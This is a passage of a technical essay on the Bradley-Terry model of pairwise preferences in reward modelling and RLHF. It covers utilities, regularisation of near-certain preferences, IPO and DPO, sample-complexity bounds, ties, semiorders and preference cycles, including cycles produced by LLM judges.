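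Suppose a judge compares prizes of $1,001, $1,000 and nothing. She occasionally presses the wrong button, so she picks $1,001 over $1,000 99% of the time, $1,000 over nothing 99% of the time, and $1,001 over nothing 99.99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits these figures almost perfectly, with scores of 9.2, 4.6 and 0, which put $1,000 halfway between $1,001 and nothing. If we treat the scores as utilities, she should be indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a coin flip for $1,001 or nothing, but she would prefer the certain $1,000. Her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for $1,000 would be very close to that for $1,001, because the extra dollar is hardly worth any risk, even though it is easy to notice.

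The two scales agree if the judge's impression of each item is its von Neumann-Morgenstern utility plus random noise, with the right distribution and the same spread for every item. Testing this requires comparisons that include lotteries, because the model can fit comparisons between guaranteed outcomes perfectly even when the condition fails, as with the three prizes. If Bradley-Terry scores are also utilities, a coin flip between two items should have a score halfway between theirs. The judge who almost always takes the $1,000 over the coin flip would fail this test.

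Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so it compares policies by their average scores. For example, one policy may sometimes produce an excellent answer and sometimes a terrible one, while another always produces a decent answer. Comparing their averages uses Bradley-Terry scores as if they were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

Developers may also add scores over the steps of a task, which requires a further assumption. The four axioms give a utility to each complete course of treatment, but they don't imply that this utility is the sum of separate rewards for each day. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Its simplest version, which doesn't discount later rewards, applies when a patient has an equal chance of receiving either of two courses of treatment, and one of the two must begin with an extra day of sedation. The axiom requires the doctor to be indifferent about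 which course gets the extra day. If she would mind it more before surgery than before antibiotics, no fixed daily reward for sedation can represent her preferences.

### Separate scores for the action and the evidence

Each item in a debate has two parts, an action and the evidence offered for it. It would be convenient to score the parts separately, with f(a) for how good the action is and g(e) for how strong the evidence is, and add the scores. Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of when an ordering of pairs allows this. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits the theory to Debreu in 1960 and to R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964.

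The two treatments fail the test immediately. The judge prefers fluids to the vasopressor given e1, so an additive score would need

f(F) + g(e1) > f(V) + g(e1)

and therefore f(F) > f(V). Given e2 she prefers the vasopressor, so f(V) > f(F). Both can't be true. A joint score J(a, e) has no such difficulty, since the 3, 2, 1 and 0 from counting are already an example.

The failure matters because, for any fixed evidence, g(e) adds the same amount to every action. An additive judge would therefore rank the treatments in the same order whatever the debaters told her, and there would be no point in holding the debate.

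In Fishburn's example of the same thing, someone planning two dinners likes variety, so she prefers steak tonight if she is having chicken tomorrow, and chicken tonight if she is having steak tomorrow. Her preference for tonight depends on tomorrow's dinner, so she can't score the two evenings separately and add the scores.

A non-additive score can sometimes be made additive without changing the ordering. Suppose actions A and B score 2 and 1 on weak evidence and 6 and 3 on strong evidence. The gap between them grows from 1 to 3, so the score cannot be a sum f(a) + g(e). Taking logarithms preserves the ordering and makes the gap about 0.69 in both cases, so the ordering has an additive score. When the order of the actions reverses, as with the two treatments, no increasing transformation can make the score additive, because increasing functions never change the order.

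Even without reversals, an additive score may not exist. Osborne and Rubinstein set a problem about someone choosing an apartment. She prefers

- 5 rooms on floor 12 to 4 rooms on floor 20,
- 4 rooms on floor 5 to 2 rooms on floor 12, and
- 2 rooms on floor 20 to 5 rooms on floor 5.

She could hold these preferences while always wanting more rooms on a given floor and a higher floor for a given number of rooms. But no additive scores can represent them. The three apartments she prefers and the three she rejects both include 5, 4 and 2 rooms once each and floors 5, 12 and 20 once each, so additive scores would give both groups the same total. Yet each preferred apartment has to score higher than the one she rejects, which would make the preferred group's total higher.

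This argument works in general. Suppose we have a list of pairs, possibly with repeats, and make a second list by reshuffling which action goes with which evidence. Any additive score gives the two lists the same total, so the first list can't win some of the line-by-line comparisons with the second and tie the rest. Fishburn proves that on a finite set, an additive score exists if no two such lists break this rule. For the two treatments, lists of two lines are enough to break it. The list (F, e1), (V, e2) beats the list (V, e1), (F, e2) on both lines, although each list contains F, V, e1 and e2 exactly once.

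When an additive score exists, the ordering can also determine distances between scores. Suppose a judge finds A with evidence e1 as good as B with evidence e2, and B with e1 as good as C with e2. Then f(A) − f(B) and f(B) − f(C) both equal g(e2) − g(e1), so B lies halfway between A and C. This requires no questions about lotteries or strength of preference. With enough ties of this kind, the additive scores are unique up to positive affine transformations, with the same multiplier for f and g. A finite set may not contain enough such ties, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* addresses uniqueness for finite sets.

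If a judge only compares actions given the same evidence, her comparisons don't link the scores for different evidence sets. We could therefore apply a different increasing function to each set's scores without changing the order of any actions she compares. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we could still add a different constant to each set's scores. For example, adding 100 to J(F, e2) and J(V, e2) would move both treatments with e2 far above both treatments with e1 without changing the model's predictions about her comparisons.

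## Bounded scores and near-certain preferences

Some evidence would make a judge choose the same option every time, which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent exactly. For example, a doctor choosing between penicillin and another antibiotic would always pick the other drug if the patient had once nearly died of an allergic reaction to penicillin. The model gives a probability below 100% for any finite score difference, because the logistic function approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. A difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%.

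### Items that always win

If the doctor compares the two drugs ten times and rejects penicillin every time, the likelihood of her answers is 93.5% when the scores are 5 apart and 99.95% when they are 10 apart. Widening the gap always raises the likelihood, so no finite scores maximize it.

We can draw an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten at least once. By L. R. Ford's 1957 theorem, which Fang and colleagues include in their survey, the fit has a unique finite solution (once we choose a zero point) if and only if we can get from any item to any other by following arrows. This is equivalent to the earlier requirement about splitting the items into two groups. When A beat B ten times out of ten and B beat C ten times out of ten, the scores were still finite because C had beaten A five times, so the arrows ran from A to B to C and back to A. Penicillin has beaten nothing, so no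 arrow leads out of it and the condition fails.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty on large scores from the log-likelihood, such as λ times the sum of the squared scores. If the two drugs score d/2 and −d/2, the penalty is λd²/2. As d grows, the log-likelihood of ten straight wins rises at a rate of 10 / (1 + exp(d)), which shrinks towards zero, while the penalty rises at a rate of λd. The best fit is where the two rates are equal:

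10 / (1 + exp(d)) = λd

For λ = 1 the gap is 1.63, which predicts that the doctor rejects penicillin 84% of the time. For λ = 0.1 it is 3.36, or 97%, and for λ = 0.01 it is 5.25, or 99.5%. The doctor gave the same answers in all three cases, so the size of the gap depends on λ, which the developer chose.

Bayesian statisticians get the same result by assuming in advance that scores follow a bell curve centered on zero. Fang and colleagues also describe a prior that is equivalent to adding invented comparisons to the data. For instance, one invented win for penicillin would make the odds 10 to 1 and the gap 2.3.

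A penalty also fixes the distance between groups of items that the judge never compares with each other. The likelihood doesn't depend on that distance, so the penalty alone sets it, and the penalty is smallest when each group's scores average zero. For the patient with low blood pressure, the two treatments given e1 would then have the same average score as the two given e2, whatever e1 and e2 contained.

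With a neural network, developers can penalise the network's weights instead. Christiano and colleagues adjusted such a penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial, because when every recorded preference is unanimous, the best-fitting rewards are infinite. A reward model gives sensible scores only because it never fits the data that closely. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

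### Limits on scores cap every preference

Theorists usually assume that scores lie between fixed limits, and a developer can impose limits on a network's output. If the limits are −B and B, two scores can differ by at most 2B, so no predicted preference probability can exceed the logistic function of 2B. This maximum is 88% for B = 1, 98% for B = 2 and 99.8% for B = 3.

With B = 1, the model predicts that the doctor would choose penicillin for the allergic patient in about one comparison in eight, because the safe antibiotic scores 1 and penicillin −1, the furthest apart they can be. The model also can't distinguish a near-certain preference from an 88% one. Suppose the safe antibiotic beats a third drug, with unpleasant but harmless side effects, 88% of the time. The third drug then needs a score of −1 too, which ties it with penicillin, although the doctor would never choose penicillin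 over it. If she also compared the third drug with penicillin, the fit would have to get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

In a debate, several arguments may each defeat the one before. An argument that beats another 99% of the time must score 4.6 points higher. Three such steps in a row span 13.8 points, so if scores are limited to [-B, B], B would have to be at least 6.9.

The logistic function can squeeze any real-valued scores between 0 and 1 without changing their order, but in the Bradley-Terry model this changes the predictions. Scores of 0 and 5 predict that the second item wins 99.3% of the time. The logistic function turns them into 0.5 and 0.993, which predict only 62%. With more than two items, rescaling the squeezed scores generally doesn't restore the original predictions. For example, scores of 0, 5 and 10 become 0.5, 0.9933 and 0.99995. Multiplying these by about 10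 restores the 99.3% preference between the first two items, but gives 52% for the last two, which should also be 99.3%. Squeezing the scores is therefore fine for a developer who only wants the highest-scoring action, but not for one who wants to predict the judge's answers.

### Two strong arguments and a weak one

Near-certain preferences cause trouble even when finite scores fit them perfectly. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how much a small change in one preference alters a preference model's predictions about others. They call a preference strong when its probability is near 0 or 1, which does not necessarily make it a preference for something much better.

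In their example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, so both i and j nearly always beat k. The odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 49. Multiplying them gives odds of 99 to 49 that i beats j, a probability of 67%. Now suppose that training leaves the first probability off by about one percentage point. If it is 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the model predicts that i beats j 99.5% of the time. If it is 0.9801, the model predicts 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 0.96 for the first case, but their own formula gives 0.995.)

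Near the original figures, the prediction for i against j changes about 22 times as fast as the probability that i beats k. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this factor has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty. Their proof covers any model in which the probability is a smooth, symmetric and increasing function of the score difference, including Thurstone's. If the two known probabilities were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the factor would exceed 2 in only about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. But real comparisons often pair a good answer with a terrible one, so near-certain preferences may be much more common than this assumption implies.

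Near-certain preferences are hard to estimate precisely from a judge's answers. An item that wins 99% of the time has a 37% chance of winning a hundred comparisons in a row, so a hundred wins hardly distinguish 99% from 99.99%. Comparing i with j directly is better than inferring the result from comparisons with k.

### How many comparisons a learner needs

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for evenly matched items and 0.0066 at a score difference of 5. On the flat part, a large change in the score difference hardly changes the judge's answers, so estimating the difference takes many comparisons. A standard error of 0.5 requires about 16 comparisons if the items are evenly matched, 600 if their scores are 5 apart and 88,000 if they are 10 apart.

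Mathematical guarantees about learning from preferences have the same problem. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed how to convert comparisons into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest slope over the range of possible differences. In the Bradley-Terry model, α is roughly exp(−R), where R is the largest difference, so the number grows as exp(2R).

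They also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the judge never makes a mistake, because her answers then give only a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's inconsistency is the only source of information about the distances between scores.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, gave the first guarantee in which the number of comparisons grows as a power of R, namely R⁷, rather than exponentially. It applies to a learner that collects new comparisons during training. They attribute the exponential growth partly to the choice of opponent. Many earlier methods compared each new response with one from the original model, but once the new policy nearly always wins, another win gives little information about which of its responses is best. Chen and colleagues instead train in about R stages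 and use the policy from each stage as the opponent in the next. Even a poor opponent lets the policy improve by a fixed amount, so after enough stages the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative.

The main proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that preference probabilities are linear in known features, though an appendix relaxes the second assumption. The improvement also matters only for very wide ranges. For R = 10, R⁷ is ten million while exp(R) is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than exp(R) only when R exceeds about 21, and at that score difference the worse item would win less than once in a billion comparisons. R⁷ is smaller than exp(2R) from about R = 7.

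The choice of opponent also mattered in an experiment. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with repeated rounds of DPO, taking the second response in each pair from either the latest policy or the original model. After two rounds, the two policies had almost the same win rate against the original model, 87.0% and 86.8%, but the average reward was −3.35 with the latest policy as opponent and −4.09 with the original model. The full method had a smaller advantage, beating the original model 73.3% of the time on prompts like those in training, against 72.4% for repeated DPO. The same reward model supplied the training preferences and judged these contests, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have preferred.

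Bounds published in 2026 still depend heavily on the range of scores. In a *dueling bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options to compare, and its regret is the total reward it loses by not picking the best. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), scores lie between −S and S, and the inverse of the smallest slope is about exp(2S), which exceeds 22,000 for S = 5.

Changing the definition of regret can avoid this factor. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measure how much less often the learner's responses win than the best policy's would, instead of how much less reward they earn. Their method still needs a margin of error for each score difference. In theory, the width of that margin is inversely proportional to the smallest slope, but in practice they replace it with an estimate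 from past comparisons. According to *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026), removing the exponential from the leading term of ordinary regret was still an open problem for general reward functions. The paper adapts an approach from logistic bandits, where researchers had found that the flattest part of the curve need not determine the result.

Fixing the range in advance doesn't necessarily remove the exponential. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) keeps all scores between 0 and 1, so no Bradley-Terry preference can exceed 73%. But its policy multiplies the scores by a number η before turning them into choice probabilities. A larger η lets the policy move further from its starting point. The paper's regret bound contains the factor η exp(2η) even when the learner receives noisy rewards instead of comparisons.

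These are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that a learner needs that many comparisons. A learner that mostly compares similar items will seldom encounter the flat part of the curve.

### Allowing for random answers

Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time changes the formula to

P(judge picks A over B) = 0.9 × logistic(u_A − u_B) + 0.05

A judge who answers at random 10% of the time in effect flips 5% of her answers, because half of the random answers match the ones she would have given anyway. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses simulated judges whose answers flip with a fixed probability.

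The correction limits how much a judge's mistakes affect the scores. Suppose A scores 10 points more than B and the judge accidentally picks B. The original formula gives a loss of 10 for that comparison, which pulls the two scores together. The corrected formula gives a loss of 3.0, which hardly increases if the gap widens further.

The correction keeps predicted answers between 5% and 95%, but the scores still have no limit. If A wins ten comparisons out of ten against B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. The correction makes infinite scores more common, because even 96 wins out of 100 exceed the 95% limit. For 90 wins out of 100, it raises the fitted gap from 2.2 to 2.8. Christiano and colleagues therefore still needed the penalty on large weights. They assumed the 10% slip rate, and if people slip less often, the correction exaggerates the distances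 between items.

### Using the probability instead of its log-odds

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different remedy, which changes what the policy maximises. In their general objective, a response scores Ψ(p) against each alternative, where p is the probability that it beats that alternative and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

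If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same best policy as training on a reward model or with DPO, because the average log-odds is then the response's score minus a constant. Near certainty, small increases in p produce large increases in log-odds. Raising p from 98% to 99% adds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, and raising it to 100% would add an infinite amount.

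Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p, so a response can never score more than 1. Suppose the judge always prefers the first of two responses, and the starting policy picks each half the time. With log-odds, the best policy always picks the first, however large τ is. With IPO, the first response beats a random draw from the starting policy 75% of the time and the second 25%, so the best policy picks the first with probability logistic(0.5/τ). That is 51% for τ = 10, 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1, so τ again controls how far the policy moves.

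A small sample can make a preference look certain when it isn't. A response that should win 80% of the time wins three comparisons out of three about half the time, and DPO then pushes the response's estimated win rate toward 100%. In an experiment with three responses and one comparison per pair, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that, at every value of τ they tried, DPO converged on the response that had won both its comparisons. IPO stayed close to the starting policy when τ was large.

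A second experiment is less convincing. Among four responses, the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the others 75% of the time, while the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. With τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this difference to the 99% preference. But the fourth response has higher average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60) and more expected wins, so a Bradley-Terry fit to all the pairs should also rank it highest. DPO's result may be due to sampling or incomplete training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to future work.

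IPO trains on each comparison by moving the log ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ) above its starting value. If a judge compares the same two responses many times, the opposing updates average out to a shift proportional to 2p − 1, so an 80% preference gets 60% of the full shift. But in a typical dataset each response appears in only one comparison, so every pair gets the full shift. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) identifies this uniform margin as a drawback because it exaggerates close preferences and plays down clear ones.

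The fixed target can even leave a pair in the wrong order, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Suppose the starting model is ten times as likely to produce the loser as the winner, and IPO's target is to raise the log of the winner-to-loser probability ratio by 1. Meeting that target exactly raises the log ratio from −2.3 to −1.3, which leaves the model 3.7 times as likely to produce the loser.

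Because Ψ is bounded, IPO limits the effect of accidental certainty, but it also limits the effect of genuine certainty. Relative to an even chance, a 100% preference gives a response of 0.5 and a 75% preference gives 0.25. The doctor's absolute refusal to give penicillin to an allergic patient therefore counts only twice as much as a 75% preference between two safe drugs.

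## Transitivity, ties and cycles

Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a preference cycle, in which a judge usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The model would need A's score to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's, which is impossible. Keeping only the ranking discards the distances between scores but doesn't solve this problem, because a weak ordering must also be transitive.

### Transitivity when choices are noisy

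When A beats B 80% of the time, B still wins sometimes, so we need a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. The various forms of stochastic transitivity each set a minimum for how often A beats C, given that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two percentages.

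*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) also defines a moderate version that uses the smaller of the two percentages. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 50% of the time under the weak condition, 70% under the moderate one and 80% under the strong one.

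Suppose we rank A at least as high as B exactly when A beats B at least half the time. This relation is a weak ordering if and only if weak stochastic transitivity holds.

The Bradley-Terry model implies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then u_A ≥ u_B ≥ u_C. The gap between A and C is therefore at least as large as either of the other gaps, and the logistic function turns a larger gap into a higher probability. The same argument works for Thurstone's model and any other model whose win probability increases with the score difference. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes the exact probability. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 90% of the time.

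Choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. In an example that writers usually credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, a boy can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. Suppose he picks each half the time. He would almost always choose a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, say 99% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires him to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least 99% of the time, but a bell would hardly affect that choice, and 51% seems more likely. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these three percentages. A ranking, which leaves out the distances between options, can still represent his preferences because they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. It puts the bicycle with the bell first and the other two tied behind it.

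### Testing three items at a time

In the Bradley-Terry model, any three items must satisfy

P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

If we write each probability in terms of strengths, both sides come to

s_A × s_B × s_C / ((s_A + s_B) × (s_B + s_C) × (s_A + s_C))

The left side of the test is the probability that three independent comparisons produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Under the model, cycles can occur by chance, but the two directions must be equally likely.

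The judge from the fitting example chose A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time. The left side is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.192 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028, so her percentages fail the test. They still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the ranking A, B, C describes her choices.

Since odds must multiply along a chain, the log-odds around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. In the example, the sum is 1.39 + 1.39 − 0.85 = 1.93. If a judge has compared every pair of items and every group of three passes this test, Bradley-Terry scores fit all her percentages exactly. However, the test needs several comparisons of each pair, which datasets for reward models seldom contain.

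### Ties

When two items have equal scores, the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of winning and gives the answer "equal" no probability. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as an even split, but then ten answers of "equal" lead to the same scores as five wins for each item. A judge who answers "equal" ten times seems sure that the items are equally good, while a judge who picks each item five times may just be guessing.

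Two extensions of the model give ties a probability of their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe the reasoning behind each. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper suggested in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives falls below a threshold. This gives

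P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + ν s_B)

with the remaining probability going to ties. The number ν is at least 1, and its logarithm is the threshold. Roger Davidson, in 1970, wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, under which A should win s_A / s_B times as often as B. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. The result is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + 2ν√(s_A s_B))

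P(tie) = 2ν√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + 2ν√(s_A s_B))

Here ν is at least 0 and is a different parameter from Rao and Kupper's ν. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good items tie half the time, which makes ν equal to 3 in Rao and Kupper's model and 1 in Davidson's. With those values, the models predict the following.

| A's score minus B's | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
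|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1.1 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 46%, 13% |
| 3.0 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

When A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, A is three times as strong as B. Among comparisons that don't end in a tie, A wins three times as often as B in both the original model and Davidson's, and five times as often in Rao and Kupper's. Both extensions still give each item a single score, and the item with the higher score is always the more likely winner, so neither can represent a cycle.

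How developers treat ties affects what the model learns. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found pairs in a popular training set that were labelled winner and loser even though GPT-4 had given both responses the same grade. In one such pair, both responses correctly say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet. Training with DPO on that pair pushes the policy towards one wording for no reason. Many developers discard close pairs.

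Chen and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep tied pairs in the training data. For machine translation, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and used an automatic metric to pick a clear pair (the best and worst translations) and a tied pair (the two closest in quality). Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse but did not hurt versions of DPO built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which learn to keep the scores of tied responses close together.

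### Differences too small to notice

A weak ordering allows ties but requires them to be transitive, and sometimes they aren't. In 1956 Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, with the sugar increasing gradually from one cube to five. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she may much prefer one cube to five.

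Luce proposed the semiorder for such cases. Each item has a score, and the judge prefers the higher-scoring of two items if their scores differ by more than a fixed threshold, and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose three cups score 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and the threshold is 1. The judge is indifferent between the middle cup and each of the others, but prefers the cup that scores 1.2 to the cup that scores 0. No weak ordering can represent these answers, because it would have to tie all three cups or separate two that the judge can't tell apart.

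Semiorders don't allow cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, each by more than the threshold, then A beats C by more than twice the threshold. The drinker's answers together also imply a finer ranking than each direct comparison shows. She can't choose between the cups that score 1.2 and 0.6, but she prefers the 1.2 cup to one that scores 0 and is indifferent between the 0.6 cup and the 0 cup. We can infer that the 1.2 cup ranks above the 0.6 cup. Rao and Kupper's model is essentially a semiorder with noise added.

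### Where cycles come from

Suppose three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Suppose one rater ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. One person's preferences can form the same cycle. A doctor might get these three rankings by comparing three treatments on effectiveness, side effects and convenience, and then, for each pair, prefer the treatment that is better on two of the three criteria.

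Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every response wins 70% against one rival and 30% against the other, so if each pair meets equally often, every response wins half its comparisons. Bradley-Terry fitting makes each response's expected wins equal its actual wins, so all three scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points. The three raters' answers also lead to equal scores. In both cases, someone who sees only the scores would conclude that judges find the responses equally good.

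The 70% cycle can't come from a group of people who each have a ranking. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A". If every answer follows from some ranking, the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%, however much the rankings vary between people or from day to day. The raters' cycle adds up to exactly 200%, but the 70% cycle adds up to 210%. Careless mistakes don't explain the excess, because flipping some answers at random moves the total towards 150%. A judge must at least sometimes apply different standards to different pairs.

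This matters for deciding whether to model cycles. Economists often treat a cycle in one person's preferences as a mistake. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with B again and less money. If cycles are mistakes, a model that removes them may be an improvement on the judge. But Condorcet's raters aren't making a mistake, and giving their three responses equal scores hides their disagreement.

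### How often cycles occur

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the best-known attempt to produce cycles in individual people's choices. Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Participants saw the chance as a shaded part of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles but the likelier one when the gambles were far apart in the series, which would produce a cycle. As in a semiorder, people would ignore differences below a threshold, but a cycle becomes possible because a second feature, the prize, decides the close cases.

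Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed inclined to choose in this way, and showed them each pair of gambles 20 times. He reported that most of the eight produced the expected cycles. Since he had selected both the gambles and the people, the result shows that cycles can happen but gives little evidence of how common they are. Even the first conclusion is open to dispute, because Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that only one of the eight students departed significantly from weak stochastic transitivity.

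In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned whether weak stochastic transitivity is the right test. Someone whose ranking changes from one day to the next can violate it even though each ranking is transitive, just as the three raters do as a group. Regenwetter and his colleagues instead asked whether a mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. After reconsidering Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, they concluded that many of the experiments designed to elicit cycles had produced data consistent with transitive preferences. Stable cycles in one person's choices therefore seem fairly rare, at least in experiments of this kind, though this doesn't rule out majority cycles among people who disagree.

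Language models that act as judges can also produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' responses to the same instructions. For each of four groups of three chatbots, the judge compared every pair of responses twice in each order, to reduce its bias towards whichever response came first. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the group, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's did on 20.9% to 22.9%. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance. Both judges date from 2023, and current ones may do better.

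GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the three chatbots were about equally good. When Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences over all the instructions and compared 20 chatbots, they found no cycles. The order of the chatbots still depended on which one served as the common opponent. Despite some cyclic judgments, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons between every pair of chatbots gave a ranking closer to that of human voters on Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%.

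Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a score can represent a majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also show that if at least three raters rank the responses at random, possibly favouring some responses over others, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. For example, if three raters rank three responses completely at random, the majority forms a cycle one time in 18. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so we should expect between six and seven such cycles.

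But a cycle somewhere among hundreds of groups may be harmless, and real raters agree about many responses, such as the obviously bad ones. If preferences are completely random, a new rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses, and equal Bradley-Terry scores describe that exactly. The cycles in that case come from the majorities in a particular panel of raters, and a different panel would have different majorities.

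### What the scores mean when the model is wrong

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model always produces scores, even when no scores can match the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that with unlimited data the fit gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences. The closest model is the one whose predicted probabilities differ least from the true ones, measured by average KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

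The weights can decide which item comes first. In the 70% cycle, suppose a judge compares A with B 100 times and each of the other pairs only 10 times. The fitted scores are 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B, so A ranks first. The fit predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, which is close to 70%, but it puts A above C and C above B when the judge prefers the opposite in both cases. If the judge had compared B with C 100 times and each of the other pairs 10 times, B would have ranked first, although only the developer's choice of what to compare would have changed, not the judge's preferences.

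When the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting scores don't depend on how often each pair is compared, because the same scores match every pair. When the model is wrong, the scores can shift with each new round of comparisons even if the judges' opinions don't, because retraining a policy changes which responses it produces.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that data can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly because of how a developer collected them. If a strong model writes all the preferred responses and a weak model independently writes all the rejected ones, the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A response's strength is then the probability that the strong model writes it divided by the probability that the weak model does. A response that the strong model is three times as likely to write as the weak model has a score of log 3, or about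 1.1. The perfect fit is no evidence about whether any person's preferences are transitive, because no person compared the responses.

Okahara and colleagues separate the part of the preferences that scores can describe from the part that they can't. They start with the log-odds for every pair and split them into a transitive part, which is a difference of scores, and a cyclic part, which runs around triangles. If we have log-odds for every pair, an item's score in the transitive part is its average log-odds against all the items, counting zero for itself. For the judge with 80%, 80% and 70%, the scores are

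- A: (0 + 1.39 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.74
- B: (−1.39 + 0 + 1.39) / 3 = 0
- C: (−0.85 − 1.39 + 0) / 3 = −0.74

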